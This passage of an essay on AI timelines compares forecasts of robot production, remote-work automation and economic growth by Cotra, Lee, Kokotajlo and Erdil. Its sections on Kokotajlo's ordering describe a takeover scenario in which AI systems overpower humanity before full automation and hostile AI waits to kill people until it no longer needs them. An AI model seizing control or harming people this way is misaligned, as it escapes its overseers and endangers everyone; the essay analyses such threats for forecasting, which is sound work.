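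If useful robots arrive only in 2031 and production expands as Denain and Rivière imagine, it might reach 5 to 10 million a year by 2034, and factories would have made roughly 10 to 20 million more robots by 2036. Cotra thinks a reasonably large population of AI systems would need millions of bodies, so that could be enough if the robots were durable, but it would fall far short of Lee's 100 million to a billion. Much of Cotra and Lee's disagreement about dates may therefore come from how many robots each thinks the machines would need. If production doubled every year, needing 100 times as many would add six or seven years to the forecast.

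### Power before full automation

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the decisive moment comes before machines can do nearly everything. In an online discussion that followed a debate about timelines in 2023, he put four milestones in the order in which he expected them:

1. AI systems can do 99 percent of the tasks that people could do remotely.
2. AI systems are able to overpower humanity.
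3. Machines can do 99 percent of all tasks, including physical ones.
4. Machines actually do 99 percent of all tasks.

The tasks in question are those of 2023. Kokotajlo reasoned that overpowering humanity would probably take agents capable of original research, but not robots sophisticated enough for every physical job. He guessed that the first three milestones would come in the same year, possibly the same month. The fourth would take longer because manufacturers have to build the robots, computing power is limited and firms don't dismiss everyone at once. He added that hostile AI systems might wait to kill people until they no longer needed them, which agrees with Cotra's account.

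A commenter objected that nothing in business changes that fast, and thought a decade was the shortest plausible gap between being able to automate work and doing so. His example was the legal work of selling a house. He thought existing AI systems could do most of it, yet solicitors hadn't replaced their staff. This is a good objection to predicting a short wait for the fourth milestone, but it doesn't affect the order of the first three.

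Lee's doubts about robots would strengthen the case for Kokotajlo's ordering. If physical work takes decades longer to automate than remote work, AI systems have more time to become powerful before machines can do everything. The ordering fails if overpowering people also requires millions of capable robots, which Kokotajlo did not rule out.

He was much less sure how fast machines would multiply afterwards. In one rough calculation, he started with 1,000 tons of self-reproducing factories that double every month. They would weigh about 4 million tons after a year and 16 billion after two. He also considered ordinary robots that take nearly a year to double. If doubling took a year, the same 24 doublings would take 24 years instead of two.

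### Erdil's longer timelines

Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI and co-wrote the review of explosive growth discussed earlier, took part in the same 2023 debate. He then expected AI that could do any remote job to be about 40 years away. On an Epoch AI podcast about a year and a half later, his estimate was 30 years. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he gave a median of about 20 years for full automation of remote work and a roughly 30 percent chance that it happens within ten.

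Erdil explained on the podcast that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected, and that he finds revenue more informative than scores in mathematics or programming. His co-host, Matthew Barnett, asked why he didn't "update all the way", since someone who keeps revising a forecast in the same direction could apparently have predicted the next revision. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised it often enough to suspect a bias. The drop in his forecast from 40 years to 20 makes Barnett's question fair, though some of the drop may come from differences in how Erdil described the milestone.

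The essay's first argument starts from the total pay of people whose jobs can be done from home, which is about $7.4 trillion a year for Americans and, by Erdil's estimate, roughly $20 trillion worldwide. He then asks when NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, would have that much revenue. It would take seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing by the same percentage, but centuries if it kept adding the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023. Erdil thinks the answer is in between, because fast growth usually slows. Revenue from internet companies, for example, doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, after inflation, at most twice more by 2025.

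A commenter pointed out that NVIDIA's revenue measures spending on AI, not the work that AI does. This is a serious weakness because investors could spend trillions of dollars on chips that automate very little, or cheaper chips could automate a great deal.

In his second argument, Erdil expects AI systems to need at least as much computing power as the people they replace, because tasks that evolution has made easy for people tend to be hard for machines. He calculates that if the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres in 20 years' time, they could perform about 10^26 operations a second, ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. Restrepo's estimates for the brain are 10 to 1,000 times as high as Erdil's, so the same data centres would at best match the world's brains and might have only a hundredth of their capacity.

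Erdil also doubts that AI systems could dramatically speed up their own development through better software alone, because he thinks they would run short of computing power for experiments and real-world data. He gives about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, progress in AI algorithms will speed up tenfold for at least a few months without a large increase in hardware. Cotra's path to 2036 relies on automated research producing much more capable systems by the early 2030s, so if Erdil is right about this, her physical milestones would probably slip too.

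Erdil's 20 years can't simply replace her ten, however, because his forecast is about remote work. Remote work includes much that machines could survive without, such as most legal work, and excludes the mining and repairs they would need. His milestone could therefore come before or after autonomy.

### Which dates lose their importance

Step 3 is the claim that whatever people still do at the end will contribute little that anyone needs. It most weakens forecasts of when every occupation will be automated. Suppose AI Impacts' respondents are right that this will happen in 2098, and the last jobs to be automated are ones that the economy can grow without and that machines don't need. Then a delay until 2150 would make little difference to growth or autonomy, though it would still matter to the people who hold those jobs.

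The same reasoning doesn't justify discounting a forecast about chip repair or mining, because machines can't be autonomous until they master such tasks or find a way around them. Lee's "never" also matters for this reason, since a world in which machines always need people to maintain them would be very different from one in which they don't, however little those people cost.

Kokotajlo's ordering also makes the autonomy date less important. If AI systems could overpower people while still depending on them, a government that planned to have its safeguards ready by 2036, or by Lee's 2076, could be too late. It would need a forecast of when AI systems could take control, and that forecast is just as urgent if the final tasks are far off. But the autonomy date would still matter to anyone living under such systems, since that is when the machines would lose a practical reason to keep people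 alive.

Forecasts of faster economic growth fall between these cases. On the Epoch AI podcast, Erdil's median estimate of the time until growth exceeds 5 percent a year was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett also gave even AI that was cheap to run and as good as humans at everything only a 70 to 80 percent chance of raising growth above 30 percent. So a forecaster can be confident about when machines will be able to do the work and still be unsure when growth will accelerate. The date on which machines learn the remaining tasks could be the most important part of a growth forecast if those tasks are bottlenecks, but forecasters can ignore it if growth doesn't depend on them.
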